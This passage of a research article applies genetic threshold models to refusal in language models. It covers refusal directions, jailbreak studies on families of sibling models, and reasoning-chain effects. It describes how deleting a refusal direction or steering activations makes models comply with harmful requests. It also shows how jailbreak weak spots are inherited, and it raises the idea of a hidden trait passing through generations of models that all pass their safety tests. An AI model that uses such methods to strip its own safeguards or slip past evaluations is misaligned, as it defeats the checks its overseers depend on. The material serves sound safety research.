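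A single peak is only weak evidence that a collection of models doesn't contain two distinct groups. Two equally large groups with the same spread show separate peaks only if their averages are more than two standard deviations apart. If the smaller group makes up 5% of the collection, the averages have to be about 3.6 standard deviations apart.

Comparing estimates at several cut-offs, as the Swedish twin study did, is a more sensitive test. If siblings' liabilities are jointly normal, their tetrachoric correlation should be the same on easy and hard prompts. (Falconer's b is less suitable because its bias changes with the incidence.) In the collection with evenly spread altered models, the correlation would be 0.46 on a prompt that half the ordinary models comply with, 0.13 on the 2% prompt, and almost zero on a prompt that 0.1% comply with. In the collection where the altered models come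 from a few bases, it would rise from 0.04 on the easiest of these prompts to 0.65 on the 2% prompt.

If prompts differ in topic as well as difficulty, the correlation might change because refusal involves more than one underlying tendency. Using prompts on the same topic, or moving the judge's cut-off on a single set of graded answers, reduces that risk.

An analyst can also compare the single normal curve with a mixture. In the mixed model for a family of AI models, the analyst lets each derived model belong to one of two groups with different average liabilities, then tests whether this version better predicts compliance in families left out of the fitting. The comparison needs many answers per model. With only one yes or no from each, the analyst would face the difficulty that Curnow and Smith describe in separating single-gene from many-cause explanations of disease. Even if the mixture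 predicts clearly better, that would not prove there are two kinds of model, because two overlapping normal curves can closely fit one skewed distribution, such as that of birth weights.

When developers say they have removed refusal, the analyst can use those statements to group the models instead of inferring the groups. The analyst can then count how often people alter the descendants of each base, and estimate inheritance from the ordinary models alone. For the last two collections in the table, tetrachoric correlations between ordinary siblings would then give the correct answers, 50% and zero.

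## Experiments inside models: is there a graded tendency to refuse?

Doctors cannot see a patient's liability, but anyone with a copy of a language model's weights can record and change the numbers the model computes as it produces an answer. If one of these numbers behaves like liability, it should predict how often the model complies, and changing it should shift the compliance rate by degrees. The main candidates are the odds that an answer opens with refusal words, the difference in likelihood between a refusing and a helpful answer, and the position of the model's internal activity along a "refusal direction". All three rise as refusal becomes more likely, so each would be liability with its sign reversed.

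### The first words of an answer

A chat model without a separate reasoning stage begins its answer right after the prompt, and its refusals tend to open with stock phrases such as "I can't". Before the model picks each token (a word or part of a word), it computes a probability for every possible token. A researcher can therefore look up the probability of a refusal opening without collecting any answers. The log odds of such an opening stay finite even if the model has refused 1,000 times in a row, so they could help where an observed refusal rate of zero or one has no finite probit.

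Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, used a simpler score, the logarithm of the probability of "I can't", with Meta's Llama 3.2 3B. They collected answers to 11,000 prompts, half of them harmful, and labeled each answer as refusal or compliance. The phrase covered about 88% of the refusals. On a balanced sample, the score had an AUROC of 0.764, meaning a randomly chosen refused prompt scored higher than a randomly chosen answered one 76.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If the scores in both groups follow normal curves of equal width, their averages are only about one standard deviation apart, and the best cut-off misclassifies 31% of prompts.

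The score also seems to be a poor estimate of the chance of refusal. When Habibi and colleagues predicted the score from 75 features of the model's internal activity, the cut-off that best separated refusals from compliance was about −28, which corresponds to a probability of less than one in a trillion. They note that the score was low even for prompts the model refused. Such low scores are hard to reconcile with a phrase that covers 88% of refusals, so the score is safer for ranking prompts than for estimating refusal rates.

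Any fixed phrase will also miss refusals that use other words. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) checked a list of refusal phrases against hand-labeled answers from a reasoning model, and the list caught only 36% of the refusals. Some refusals contain no refusing words. In *Refusal Steering*, García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025) give the example of a Chinese model that answered a sensitive political question with a paragraph of official talking points.

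Developers can avoid this problem by training the model to label its refusals. Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal Tokens*, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on answers that each began with a special marker, one for refusals and another for ordinary replies. The fine-tuned model produces the refusal marker only if that marker's probability exceeds a threshold T, which the user chooses. Raising T makes the model answer more prompts and requires no retraining.

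T is a literal threshold. From compliance rates alone, a researcher cannot distinguish higher liability from a lower threshold, but here the two are separate, because the marker's probability depends on the weights and the prompt, while T is a setting. If a descendant of such a model complied more often at the same T, the researcher could check whether the probabilities had changed. The marker doesn't guarantee that the text after it will be a refusal, so Jain and colleagues still used a judge to measure refusal rates. They also trained a version with five refusal markers, and therefore five liabilities, for categories such as unsafe, incomplete and unsupported requests, so that users could control each category separately.

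### Comparing whole answers

A second candidate takes in the whole answer. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, define the refusal preference margin as

m = log p(refusing answer | prompt) − log p(helpful answer | prompt).

They use it to explain why safety training makes models decline harmless requests that look risky. A small training step that teaches the model to refuse a harmful request also changes the margin on a harmless one. The margin rises if the step is more like one that would teach the model to refuse the harmless request than one that would teach it to reply helpfully. For small steps, the change is proportional to step size. Training can therefore move a model towards refusal long before any answer changes, as the threshold model assumes. But calculus implies the same proportionality for any quantity that depends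 smoothly on the weights, so it is not evidence that the margin predicts behavior.

A margin of zero is also a misleading threshold. The log-likelihood of an answer is a sum over its tokens, so long answers score lower than short ones. A 10-token refusal averaging −1 per token totals −10, while a 200-token helpful answer averaging −0.5 totals −100. The margin is then +90 in favor of refusal, even though the helpful answer's tokens are easier to predict on average. Averaging per token reduces this problem. Comparing two models on the same pair of answers does too, because the lengths are then the same for both models. Even so, the margin covers only one refusal and one helpful reply out of the many a model could write.

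García-Ferrero and colleagues instead score the answers the model writes. They sample several answers to a prompt, have a judge rate each from −1 (compliance) to +1 (refusal), and average the ratings, giving more weight to likelier answers. If the weights are equal and every rating is either −1 or +1, the score is twice the refusal rate minus one, so seven refusals in ten answers score 0.4. The score is a percentage on a different scale, with the same floor (full compliance) and ceiling (full refusal).

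### The refusal direction

The third candidate comes from the model's activations. At each layer, the model represents each token by a long list of numbers, which one can treat as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues reported that refusal in chat models depends largely on a single direction in that space. To find it, a researcher records the activations at one layer and token while the model reads harmful instructions, does the same for harmless ones, and subtracts the averages:

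r = mean activation on harmful instructions − mean activation on harmless instructions.

Each prompt's position along the direction is then a single number, x · r / |r|, where x is the prompt's activation. Deleting the direction from the activations makes models comply with harmful requests, and adding it makes them refuse harmless ones. At the layer Habibi and colleagues chose in Llama 3.2 3B, deleting the direction stopped the model from refusing any of the harmful test prompts, and adding it made the model refuse 94% of the harmless ones.

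That shows the direction matters, but a liability should also predict how often a model refuses each prompt. Chang and colleagues tested this in models with one billion parameters. Within each of twelve models, position along the refusal direction had a correlation between −0.55 and −0.78 with the non-refusal rate across jailbreak prompts, after correction for sampling noise. In a harder test, they compared pairs of models that had the same training data and safety training but came from separate pretraining runs. For each prompt, they checked whether the model further along its own refusal direction also refused more often. Across 72 such pairs, differences in position had a correlation of 0.575 with differences in refusal, and so accounted for about a third of their variance.

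The correlation depends heavily on the layer and token where it is measured. The 0.575 comes from layer 13, at the last token before the answer. At layer 11, one token earlier, the correlation was 0.306, and at the five tokens before that it never exceeded 0.23 in any layer. Chang and colleagues chose layer 13 after exploring the original twelve models and then tested it on new ones, so the figure is not just the best of many attempts. At the same layer and token, the refusal-word score had a correlation of only 0.349, and controlling for it reduced the direction's correlation only slightly, to 0.528. Position along the direction therefore contains information about refusal that the word score does not.

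Another problem is that raw positions could be compared among descendants of one base, but not across bases. Models with the same base had nearly parallel refusal directions, with an average cosine of 0.947 (1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones). Between models from different pretraining runs, the average was −0.021. To compare models across bases, Chang and colleagues rescaled each model's positions to an average of zero. This removes any overall difference between models in readiness to refuse, which is one of the things a heritability estimate is supposed to explain.

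### A slope in the refusal rate

In Appendix F.8 of their paper, Chang and colleagues tested how shifting one model's position along its refusal direction affected refusal. They added a fixed amount along that direction at layer 13, at the last token of the prompt and at every token of the answer. They tried seven amounts, from −2 to +2 standard deviations of the model's positions across prompts, and collected 20 answers to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts at each amount.

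The average non-refusal rate fell at every step. The table gives the two extremes and the middle, with probits and log odds calculated from the published rates.

| Shift along the refusal direction | Average non-refusal rate | Probit | Log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 standard deviations | 74.1% | 0.65 | 1.05 |
| None | 48.4% | −0.04 | −0.06 |
| +2 standard deviations | 21.4% | −0.79 | −1.30 |

The researchers describe the effect of shifts of up to half a standard deviation as "a slope, not a step". If refusal were a single switch for the whole model, the refusal rate would have stayed level and then dropped. But the average over 3,212 prompts would also slope if each prompt flipped abruptly at its own point, just as Falconer's sharp threshold produces incidences of every size, so the slope doesn't show that individual prompts respond smoothly.

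These averages cannot show whether percentages or probits are the right scale, because they never came close enough to 0% or 100% to separate the two. The rate fell by 25.7 and 27.0 percentage points over the two halves of the range, or by 0.69 and 0.75 probits, so the three points are nearly straight on either scale. Between the extremes, a straight line in percentages predicts a middle rate of 47.8% and a straight line in probits predicts 47.1%, which slightly favors percentages. The steepness around the middle slightly favors probits. Moving from −0.5 to +0.5 lowered the rate by 14.0 points (confidence interval 13.6 to 14.5), compared with predictions of 13.2 points from the line in percentages and 14.2 from the line in probits.

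The rates for individual prompts are better evidence. If the shift changed every prompt's rate by the same number of percentage points, the rates before and after would correlate perfectly. An equal shift in liability lowers the correlation because rates can't fall below 0% or rise above 100%, so they change less near those limits. The measured correlation was about 0.99 for shifts of half a standard deviation in either direction, 0.881 at −2 standard deviations and 0.869 at +2.

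A rough calculation shows that a single liability scale could produce these figures. The reliability of the rates in similar models implies that the standard deviation of liability across prompts is about 1.5 times that of the sampling noise. With that spread, shifting every prompt's liability equally, by enough to reproduce the average rates, would give correlations of about 0.89 and 0.87. These are close to the observed correlations, but the calculation assumes that liabilities are normally distributed across prompts, and the correlations could drop by a similar amount if some prompts were more sensitive to the shift than others.

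Judge errors make the exact shape of the curve uncertain. In a check of answers from four unaltered models, the automated judge labeled 212 of about 800 refusals (26%) as non-refusals. At +2, it labeled only 21.4% of all answers as non-refusals, so it must have missed a smaller share of refusals there. Some of the slope may therefore reflect refusals becoming easier to recognise.

### Giving one model another's values

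The shift moved all prompts by the same amount. Chang and colleagues next gave each prompt its own shift, to see whether position explains why two models refuse different prompts. For each prompt, they set model M's position to match that of another model, O, measuring positions in standard deviations from each model's own average. O came from a different pretraining run on the same data. The edit used only M's refusal direction, so M received just one number per prompt from O.

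Before the edit, the per-prompt non-refusal rates of such a pair had a correlation of about 0.8. M's rates had a correlation of about 0.98 with those of its "twin", a model from the same base and the same safety training with a different seed. The researchers measured how much of this gap the edit closed:

closure = (r(edited M, O) − r(M, O)) / (r(M, twin) − r(M, O)).

A closure of 0 means no change, and 1 means the edited model resembles O as closely as M resembles its twin. In the first three pairs, the correlation with O rose from 0.80–0.84 to about 0.90. Across all 12 pairs, closure averaged 0.492 and ranged from 0.395 to 0.622.

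The controls show that the values have to be matched to the right prompts. When the researchers shuffled O's values among the prompts, closure was −1.229. For a pair that started at a correlation of 0.82, this means a drop to about 0.62, so the shuffled values made the models much less similar. Values from O's twin worked as well as O's own, with a closure of 0.498. The same procedure at layer 11 produced almost no closure on average.

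This is the best available evidence that something like liability exists inside a model, but position along this direction is at most part of it, since about half of the gap remained. The models also came from a single data recipe and had only a billion parameters. Because each model's positions averaged zero, the edit changed which prompts M refused but hardly changed how many. In the mixed model's terms, the transplant supports a measurable base-model-by-prompt effect but leaves open whether position explains the base-model effect, which is the overall readiness to comply.

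### Several directions, one dial?

A single liability scale would be hard to defend if different refusals had unrelated causes. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) estimated separate directions for eleven kinds of refusal, including refusals to help with crimes, to give professional advice and to answer incomplete questions. In Google's Gemma 2 9B, the cosine between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were close to perpendicular. Repeated estimates for the same kind of refusal agreed at 0.95 or better, so these differences are not sampling error.

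The researchers then added each direction to the model's activity at increasing strengths and counted how many benign prompts the model refused. Four of the eleven directions show the range of results.

| Direction estimated from | Strength 10 | Strength 30 | Strength 60 | Strength 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete requests | 20% | 38% | 47% | 88% |
| Requests that treat the model as human | 24% | 38% | 66% | 97% |
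| Help with crimes | 22% | 66% | 100% | 100% |
| Unqualified professional advice | 29% | 82% | 100% | 100% |

Joad and colleagues conclude that all the directions act as one shared control knob. The agreement at strength 100 only weakly supports this, because any push strong enough to make a model refuse nearly everything would produce it. At strength 30, the eleven directions produced refusal rates from 38% to 82%, a difference of 1.2 probits.

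Comparing the directions at different strengths gives a better argument that they act on a shared scale. At strength 60, the direction for requests that treat the model as human produced refusal of 66% of benign prompts and 100% of harmful ones. At strength 30, the direction for help with crimes produced refusal of 66% and 98%. The two could therefore move the model along the same scale, with the second moving it about twice as far per unit of strength.

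Removing any one of the eleven directions, however, made Gemma answer at most 14% of the harmful prompts it had previously refused, while removing a direction estimated from all eleven kinds together made it answer 81%. Refusal in Gemma thus has a large common part, but no direction estimated from a single kind of refusal captures it. The directions also changed the reasons Gemma gave for refusing, which a judge who records only refusal or compliance would miss. With the direction for requests that treat it as human, Gemma always cited its own inability to act, while the directions based on harmful requests mostly produced ethical objections.

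Some kinds of refusal can also change separately from others. García-Ferrero and colleagues removed a Chinese model's refusals on sensitive political topics, and the model still refused harmful requests. If fine-tuned models also differ from their siblings in some kinds of refusal but not others, the mixed model needs its derived-model-by-prompt effect or a separate liability for each topic.

Refusing a request may also be partly separate from recognising that it is harmful. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) cites work from 2025 showing that models can represent the two separately. A model might comply because it failed to recognise the harm, or because it recognised the harm but did not refuse. A prompt that disguises its purpose would affect recognition, and fine-tuning that discourages refusal could affect refusal itself. Both would look like an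 increase in the same liability to a researcher who saw only compliance rates.

Chen and colleagues offer a hint of how separate signals could end up on one scale. In plots of Llama 2's activations, harmful prompts and harmless prompts that the model tends to refuse formed distinct groups in a middle layer but increasingly overlapped in later ones. But such plots show only two dimensions, and the researchers judged the overlap by eye.

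Harm is hard to measure separately from refusal. Chang and colleagues estimated a "harm direction" from the last token of each instruction, but a prompt's position along it barely helped predict which of two models would refuse the prompt. This doesn't show that harm and refusal are separate, because in 71 of 75 pretraining runs the identity of that last token explained at least 97% of the variation in position. Most of the harmful instructions used to find the direction ended in a word, while most of the harmless ones did not. The direction therefore largely reflected how the instruction ended, and the researchers stopped using it for comparison. The refusal direction passed the equivalent check. Its correlation with differences in refusal was essentially unchanged, at 0.580, when they compared only prompts with the same last token.

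### Models that reason before they answer

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before answering, so the activations at the end of the prompt may not determine whether they refuse. Yamaguchi and colleagues tested four such models on up to 2,446 harmful and borderline prompts. They generated five chains of thought for each prompt and five answers from each chain, and a judge scored each answer from 0 for refusal to 1 for full compliance. If the prompt alone determined the outcome, the scores would vary as much among the five answers from one chain as among all 25 answers to the prompt.

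Answers varied less within a chain. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1, the average standard deviation fell from 0.212 across all answers to 0.108 within a chain. Some of that drop comes from sample size, because a standard deviation based on five answers tends to be smaller than one based on 25, especially when the outcome rarely changes. Sample size cannot explain the drop from 0.045 to 0.003 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. It also cannot explain why the distilled Llama model, given one request for help with identity theft, always complied after two of its five chains and always refused after the other three.

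For some prompts, the first sentence of the reasoning decided the outcome. When the researchers made the distilled Llama model start its reasoning with "I'm trying to figure out how someone might commit identity theft", its average score was 0.98. When the reasoning started with "someone is asking me how to commit identity theft", the score was zero. The two openings had similar effects in a second model distilled from R1. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome was settled more gradually as the reasoning went on.

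Using the same distilled Llama model, Yang and colleagues found that the written reasoning does not replace the internal signal. They chose 100 harmful requests that the model refused and pushed its activations away from refusal.

| Activations | Reasoning | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | Original | 0% |
| Pushed towards compliance | Original | 39% |
| Pushed towards compliance | None | 70% |
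| Pushed towards compliance | Rewritten under the push | 94% |
| Unaltered | Taken from the pushed model | 48% |

Either one can change the outcome alone, and together they change it in nearly every case. The original reasoning also reduced compliance, which was 31 points higher without it. These figures come from one model, with one answer per request.

A threshold model can account for written reasoning with a chain-of-thought effect, which takes a new value each time the language model reasons about a prompt. Without this effect, a researcher would treat answers from the same chain as independent. The 25 answers to the identity-theft prompt provide only five independent outcomes, because all the answers from each chain were the same. Estimating a reasoning model's compliance rate therefore requires many chains of thought per prompt, and more answers from the same few chains add little.

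## Experiments with repeated training: how alike are sibling models?

Chang and colleagues could transplant values between related models because they had first trained a large family of them, the closest thing so far to a twin study of refusal. They started with DataDecide, a public collection of base models built from 25 data recipes. Each recipe is a body of text with its own rules for filtering and mixing. For each recipe, the collection has three base models with one billion parameters, trained on the same text from different pretraining seeds. A pretraining seed sets a model's random starting weights and the order of its training text.

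Chang and colleagues gave each of these 75 base models the same safety training twice, changing only the order of the training examples. They tested each of the 150 resulting models 20 times on each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts to measure its non-refusal rate on each prompt. For each pair of models, they correlated the two models' rates across prompts. A high correlation means that the same jailbreaks tend to work on both models.

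| What the two models share | Average correlation | Range over single pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.984 | 0.966 to 0.994 |
| Data recipe only | 0.811 | 0.716 to 0.857 |
| Neither | 0.779 | 0.456 to 0.863 |

The averages came in this order for all 25 recipes. Moving to a different base model lowers the correlation by 0.173, and changing the recipe as well lowers it by only another 0.032. Two companies could therefore train separately on the same text, with the same safety training, and end up with models that have noticeably different weak spots.

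The models that share a base are like twins raised together, because their training was almost identical. The researchers repeated the experiment on one recipe with other public safety data and found nearly the same gap between twins and other pairs (0.178, compared with 0.175), but both models in each pair still had the same data. The 0.984 shows that the order of examples matters little, but it doesn't measure how alike two developers' fine-tuned versions of one base would be.

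### Taking out the sampling noise

Twenty answers give only a rough estimate of a model's rate on a prompt, so even a model compared with itself would not reach a correlation of 1. Chang and colleagues removed this noise with a formula that the psychologist Charles Spearman published in 1904:

corrected correlation = r / √(ρ₁ × ρ₂).

Here r is the correlation between the measured rates of two models, and ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the models' reliabilities. A model's reliability is the correlation between its measured rates and those it would produce in a fresh set of 20 answers. To estimate it, the researchers split the model's answers into odd-numbered and even-numbered ones and correlated the rates from the two halves. Rates based on 10 answers are noisier than rates based on 20, so they adjusted this correlation, h, up to 2h / (1 + h). For example, if h is 0.896, the reliability is 0.945.

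In a first batch of twelve models from one recipe, twins had an uncorrected correlation of 0.930 and other pairs 0.767. Correcting these figures by dividing by a typical reliability of 0.945 gives 0.984 and 0.81. The researchers also retrained the twelve models with the same bases and seeds, changing only how they divided the work among processors. The two versions correlated at 0.945 before correction and 0.9999 after, which is good evidence that the correction works.

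The automated judge may still exaggerate the resemblance between twins, because they write very similar answers and it may make the same mistake on both. Two authors therefore labeled 1,200 answers from four models without seeing the judge's labels. By their labels, twins correlated at 0.635 and pairs sharing only a recipe at 0.479, a difference of 0.156 with a confidence interval from 0.036 to 0.294. All these correlations are low because each rate came from three answers and the correlations were not corrected for this. The judge's labels gave a difference of 0.203 on the same answers. The twins' extra resemblance is real, but its exact size is uncertain.

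### Same seed, different model

Twins share both a pretraining seed and a finished set of weights. To find out which matters, Chang and colleagues retrained one base model twice from its original seed, with the same starting weights and text order. Graphics processors don't always add numbers in the same order, which causes tiny rounding differences. In a test of such reruns, the weights already differed after one training step. By the end of training, the first rerun was 94% as far from the original as a model with a different seed would be.

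After safety training, models from these three runs correlated at 0.844 on average, much closer to the 0.814 for different seeds of the same recipe than to the 0.985 for twins. In two further reruns, one model shared only its starting weights with an existing model and the other shared only its text order. Neither raised the correlation detectably. A developer who repeats a training run exactly gets a model little closer to the original than any other run on the same text would produce, so whether a model inherits weak spots depends on copying the finished weights.

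### How often models fail, and where

After correcting for judge errors, Chang and colleagues split the variance in the overall non-refusal rate among the 150 models by source. Their estimates, which have wide confidence intervals, are 49% for the data recipe (12% to 70%), 32% for the base model within its recipe (16% to 59%) and 19% for the post-training seed (11% to 37%).

The correlations give a rough version of the same split for the pattern of weak spots. If every model's rates vary equally from prompt to prompt, unrelated models share 0.779 of that variance, because some jailbreaks are stronger than others. A shared recipe adds 0.032, a shared run adds 0.173, and the remaining 0.016 comes from the post-training seed. The last column of this table shows the split without the part common to all models.

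| Source of differences between models | Overall non-refusal rate | Pattern across prompts (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| Data recipe | 49% | 14% |
| Pretraining run | 32% | 78% |
| Post-training seed | 19% | 7% |

A derived model inherits the effects of both the recipe and the particular run used to train its base. In the mixed model for families, the base model's level share is therefore 81% and its pattern share about 93%. Both shares would probably be lower among released models, because their developers use different data and methods.

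The pattern is distinctive enough to identify a model's origin. When the researchers matched each model to the one with the most similar rates among candidates from all 75 runs, they found its twin every time. With 50 random prompts, they still found it 98% of the time. They tested this only across post-training seeds, not across different kinds of fine-tuning. The pattern also matters for ranking attacks. The most effective of 91 jailbreak templates was the same for both twins in 67% of pairs, but for models from different runs of the same recipe it was the same in only 27%.

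The split of variation in the overall rate is much less secure, because it depends heavily on one recipe, which kept only the top 3% of documents by one quality filter. Before correction for judge errors, that recipe had an average non-refusal rate of 66.4%, and the next highest recipe had 57.6%. A rough calculation from the published variances suggests that the top-3% recipe produces about half the variation among recipe averages. Without it, the share of variation due to recipe would fall from 51% (before correction) to just under 30%.

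The shares also depend on which classifier judges the answers. The 49% and 32% come from WildGuard, a classifier that detects refusals. With another classifier, Qwen3Guard, the data recipe's share is 23% and the base model's is 49%. On answers where the two judges agree, each share is just under 40%. Neither judge is clearly better. In a check against human labels, WildGuard was 88% accurate overall and Qwen3Guard 90%, and when they disagreed, Qwen3Guard was correct about 60% of the time.

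WildGuard's errors are also large compared with the differences under study. The average non-refusal rate was 52.8% by WildGuard's labels and 27.8% after correction using the human check. The researchers applied the same correction to every model, so it would not remove the bias if WildGuard made more mistakes on some recipes than on others. They found no sign that it did, but with only about 16 checked answers per recipe they could easily have missed it. Twins' extra resemblance across prompts, however, appears with either judge, at 0.173 with WildGuard and 0.147 with Qwen3Guard in the first twelve models.

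### What a liability scale would change

Chang and colleagues calculated all these correlations and shares from percentages. Converting to liabilities would make little difference for the overall rate, because the models' corrected rates lie between 21% and 36%, well away from 0% and 100%. The choice of judge affects the results far more than this conversion would.

A model's refusal rate on an individual prompt is often 0% or 100%. In the 1B models trained on the main recipe, a model refused 11.6% of prompts in all 20 answers and 8.5% in none. A normal curve of liabilities fitted to the models' mean refusal rate of 49.1% and the variance of their rates across prompts predicts similar figures, 11% and 10%.

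On this curve, the correlations of 0.984, 0.811 and 0.779 between rates correspond to about 0.99, 0.84 and 0.81 between liabilities. The gap between twins and pairs that share only a recipe shrinks from 0.17 to 0.15, so the conclusion still holds. This calculation assumes that the two models' liabilities are jointly normal across prompts. Liability here means liability to give an answer that WildGuard counts as a non-refusal.

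The ceiling is a bigger concern for smaller models. Chang and colleagues gave the same safety training to models with 150 million parameters, whose non-refusal rates averaged 78.4%, with a variance across prompts of 0.042. That is about a third of the 0.122 in the 1B models. If only the average liability had changed, the variance under the normal curve would have been about 0.08, so the ceiling explains roughly half of the drop. The other half suggests that prompts differ less in difficulty for the small models, relative to the sampling noise.

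A narrower range of difficulty lowers correlations because the models have less variation in common, which complicates comparing the two sizes. Sharing a run adds 0.204 to the correlation at 150M and 0.171 at 1B, but in absolute terms, separate runs differ more in their weak spots at 1B. Multiplying these increases by the variance of the rates, with sampling noise removed, gives 0.007 at 150M and 0.020 at 1B.

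### A fourfold table of prompts

The study's closest equivalent to Falconer's data is a count of prompts that almost always succeed. Chang and colleagues called a prompt reliably vulnerable if a model failed to refuse it at least nine times in ten. A prompt that met this standard for one model also met it for its twin 75.0% of the time, compared with 60.9% for models sharing only a recipe and 58.7% for models sharing neither.

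These percentages correspond to the risk among patients' relatives. A tetrachoric correlation also needs the incidence, which here is the share of all prompts that are reliably vulnerable for a model. The paper's main text doesn't give this share, but the researchers have released the labels needed to count it. It must be at least 8.5% for the main recipe, because it includes prompts that a model never refused. The normal curve gives an estimate between a fifth and a quarter. The next table shows how much the correlation depends on this share.

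| Assumed share of reliably vulnerable prompts | Twins | Same recipe only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| 25% | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.68 |

Even with the right incidence, these correlations would not be heritabilities. In a medical study, each pair of relatives adds one count to the fourfold table. Here, each prompt adds a count for the same two models, so the prompts are the sampled units. The correlation measures how much the two models agree about which prompts are dangerous, and even unrelated models agree about that a great deal.

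To measure how much of the resemblance comes from the prompts themselves, the researchers analyzed HarmBench prompts, which combine 300 harmful requests with the 91 templates. For every model, they estimated how strong each template was and how hard each request was to refuse, then subtracted both. This left the effect of combining a particular template with a particular request. On this remainder, pairs sharing only a recipe correlated at about 0.42, and the gap between their correlation and that of twins grew from 0.210 to 0.525.

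To estimate heritability, a researcher would have to treat models as the sampled units. For example, the researcher could test, for each prompt, whether twins of the models it breaks are more likely to break than other models are. Fitting the mixed model to the released counts would do this for all prompts at once. The sample would be 75 base models from 25 recipes, and adding prompts would not enlarge it.

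### Different seeds, data and benchmarks

The results of ordinary fine-tuning can vary more from seed to seed. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two base models on two sets of harmless instructions, Dolly and Alpaca, with five seeds for each combination. They measured the share of 440 unsafe requests that each model fulfilled. The seed mattered most for a small Llama model after four passes through Dolly, where its share ranged from 0.73 to 0.82.

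This is a difference of 0.30 probits, which would raise a score of 2% to only 4%. Some of it may be sampling noise, because the models chose their words partly at random. But with 440 requests, such noise should give a score a standard deviation of at most about 2 points, and a range of 9 points among five models suggests a standard deviation of nearly 4. The seed probably contributed, although the researchers picked out this case because it showed the largest difference. The variance shares in the study by Chang and colleagues imply a standard deviation of about 2 points between post-training seeds.

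The content of the training data had a clearer effect. When Fraser and colleagues also fine-tuned the Llama model on its own answers to the same questions, harmfulness rose much less than with the original answers. A study that changes only the seed therefore leaves out an important part of a derived model's environment.

*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* used a wider range of data, with four base models, five datasets and four settings of the fine-tuning method. For most combinations of base and dataset, the paper lists the harmfulness rate of the most accurate model, which is enough to estimate roughly how much of the variation comes from the base. Among models fine-tuned on math problems or science questions, differences between bases account for 72% of the variation in harmfulness when rates are expressed as percentages and 73% when they are converted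 to probits. Eight models are too few for a reliable estimate, but the choice of scale clearly makes little difference here.

Adding the four models fine-tuned on ARC, a set of multiple-choice questions, lowers the base model's share to 26% on the percentage scale and 32% on the probit scale. Much of that drop is probably an artifact, because some of these models had learned to answer everything with a single letter, including requests for dangerous help, and the judge labeled many of these letters unsafe. An analyst who didn't read the answers might conclude that the base model has little effect.

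The choice of benchmark can reverse the apparent effect of fine-tuning. After training on math problems, a Llama model with eight billion parameters scored as less harmful than its base on one set of unsafe requests and more harmful on another. Converting the rates to liabilities cannot reconcile the two results, so an analyst would need the mixed model's effect for each combination of derived model and prompt.

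In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) ran an experiment similar to a study of twins raised apart. They fine-tuned two base models on each of two instruction datasets, with three seeds per combination, and scored the resulting models on 32 cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with "90% survival" to one with "10% mortality". Models with the same base had more similar biases than models with the same fine-tuning data.

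This result agrees with the importance of the base model for jailbreaks, but the two bases, OLMo and T5, differ in much more than their pretraining runs. A check on versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned gave the same result. Still, the comparison covers very few bases, and none of the biases is a tendency to refuse.

### Equal refusal, unequal loss

Siblings may also differ in ways that don't show in their refusal rates until someone trains them further. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made six branches from one partly trained model. They trained each branch on a different kind of text for a final 500 million tokens, about 1% of its training so far. All six then had the same instruction training, which taught them to refuse harmful requests, followed by preference training, which rewards the more helpful of two answers.

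After instruction training, the branch that had been trained on general web text refused 89.5% of harmful requests, and the branch that had been trained on safety text refused 88.2%. Preference training then weakened refusal in both, but by different amounts. The table shows the share of requests each branch did not refuse.

| Final text | Before preference training | After | Rise in points | Rise in probits |
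|---|---|---|---|---|
| General web text | 10.5% | 42.7% | 32.2 | 1.07 |
| Safety text | 11.8% | 35.8% | 24.0 | 0.82 |

The web branch started slightly lower and ended higher. No scale that preserves the order of the rates can make the two shifts equal, so the difference doesn't come from measuring in percentages. The starting gap could be chance, but the branches would have responded differently even from equal starting points. The earlier forecast of a rise from 2% to 6.0% assumed equal shifts, but here the same training shifted two closely related models by amounts that differ by nearly a third.

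Lu and colleagues also ruled out some simple explanations. They trained two branches on the same safety text and the same web text in opposite orders, and refusal fell much less in the branch that got the safety text last. The protection also appeared with reinforcement learning on arithmetic. Both branches learned the task equally well, but refusal fell by 16.9 points in the web branch and 6.1 points in the safety branch. The safety branch also refused more harmless requests, so the effect was not purely a gain in safety.

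The effect nearly disappeared when the researchers started from a model already trained on four trillion tokens, so that the final text made up only about 0.01% of its training. On AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, the web and safety branches of this model refused 99.7% and 99.9% of requests. That is a difference of about one request, but in probits it is 0.34, more than the 0.25 between the two rises in the table. On the other two benchmarks the safety branch refused slightly less often than the web branch.

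A threshold model can explain the original result in two ways. The safety text may have made liability harder to shift, or it may have left more of the branch's refusals far below the threshold. If liability varied about 30% more from prompt to prompt in the safety branch, and its average was correspondingly lower, equal shifts would produce all four rates in the table. Lu and colleagues collected only one answer per prompt, generated by always choosing the most likely next word, so their refusal rates cannot distinguish between these explanations. They also compared the branches along the refusal direction, which did not cleanly separate them. Sampling many answers to each prompt before preference training would be a better test, because prompts close to the threshold should already produce occasional compliance.

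## Experiments with chains of models: a trait present but not shown

Wright's three-toed guinea pigs could pass on a tendency toward a fourth toe without having one themselves. Under a threshold model, a line of AI models could likewise pass on a raised liability for generations while every model in it passed its safety tests. The most direct test of this idea used a harmless preference for owls rather than refusal. It relied on subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a trait from a teacher's outputs that have no visible connection to it.

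### Ten generations of number sequences

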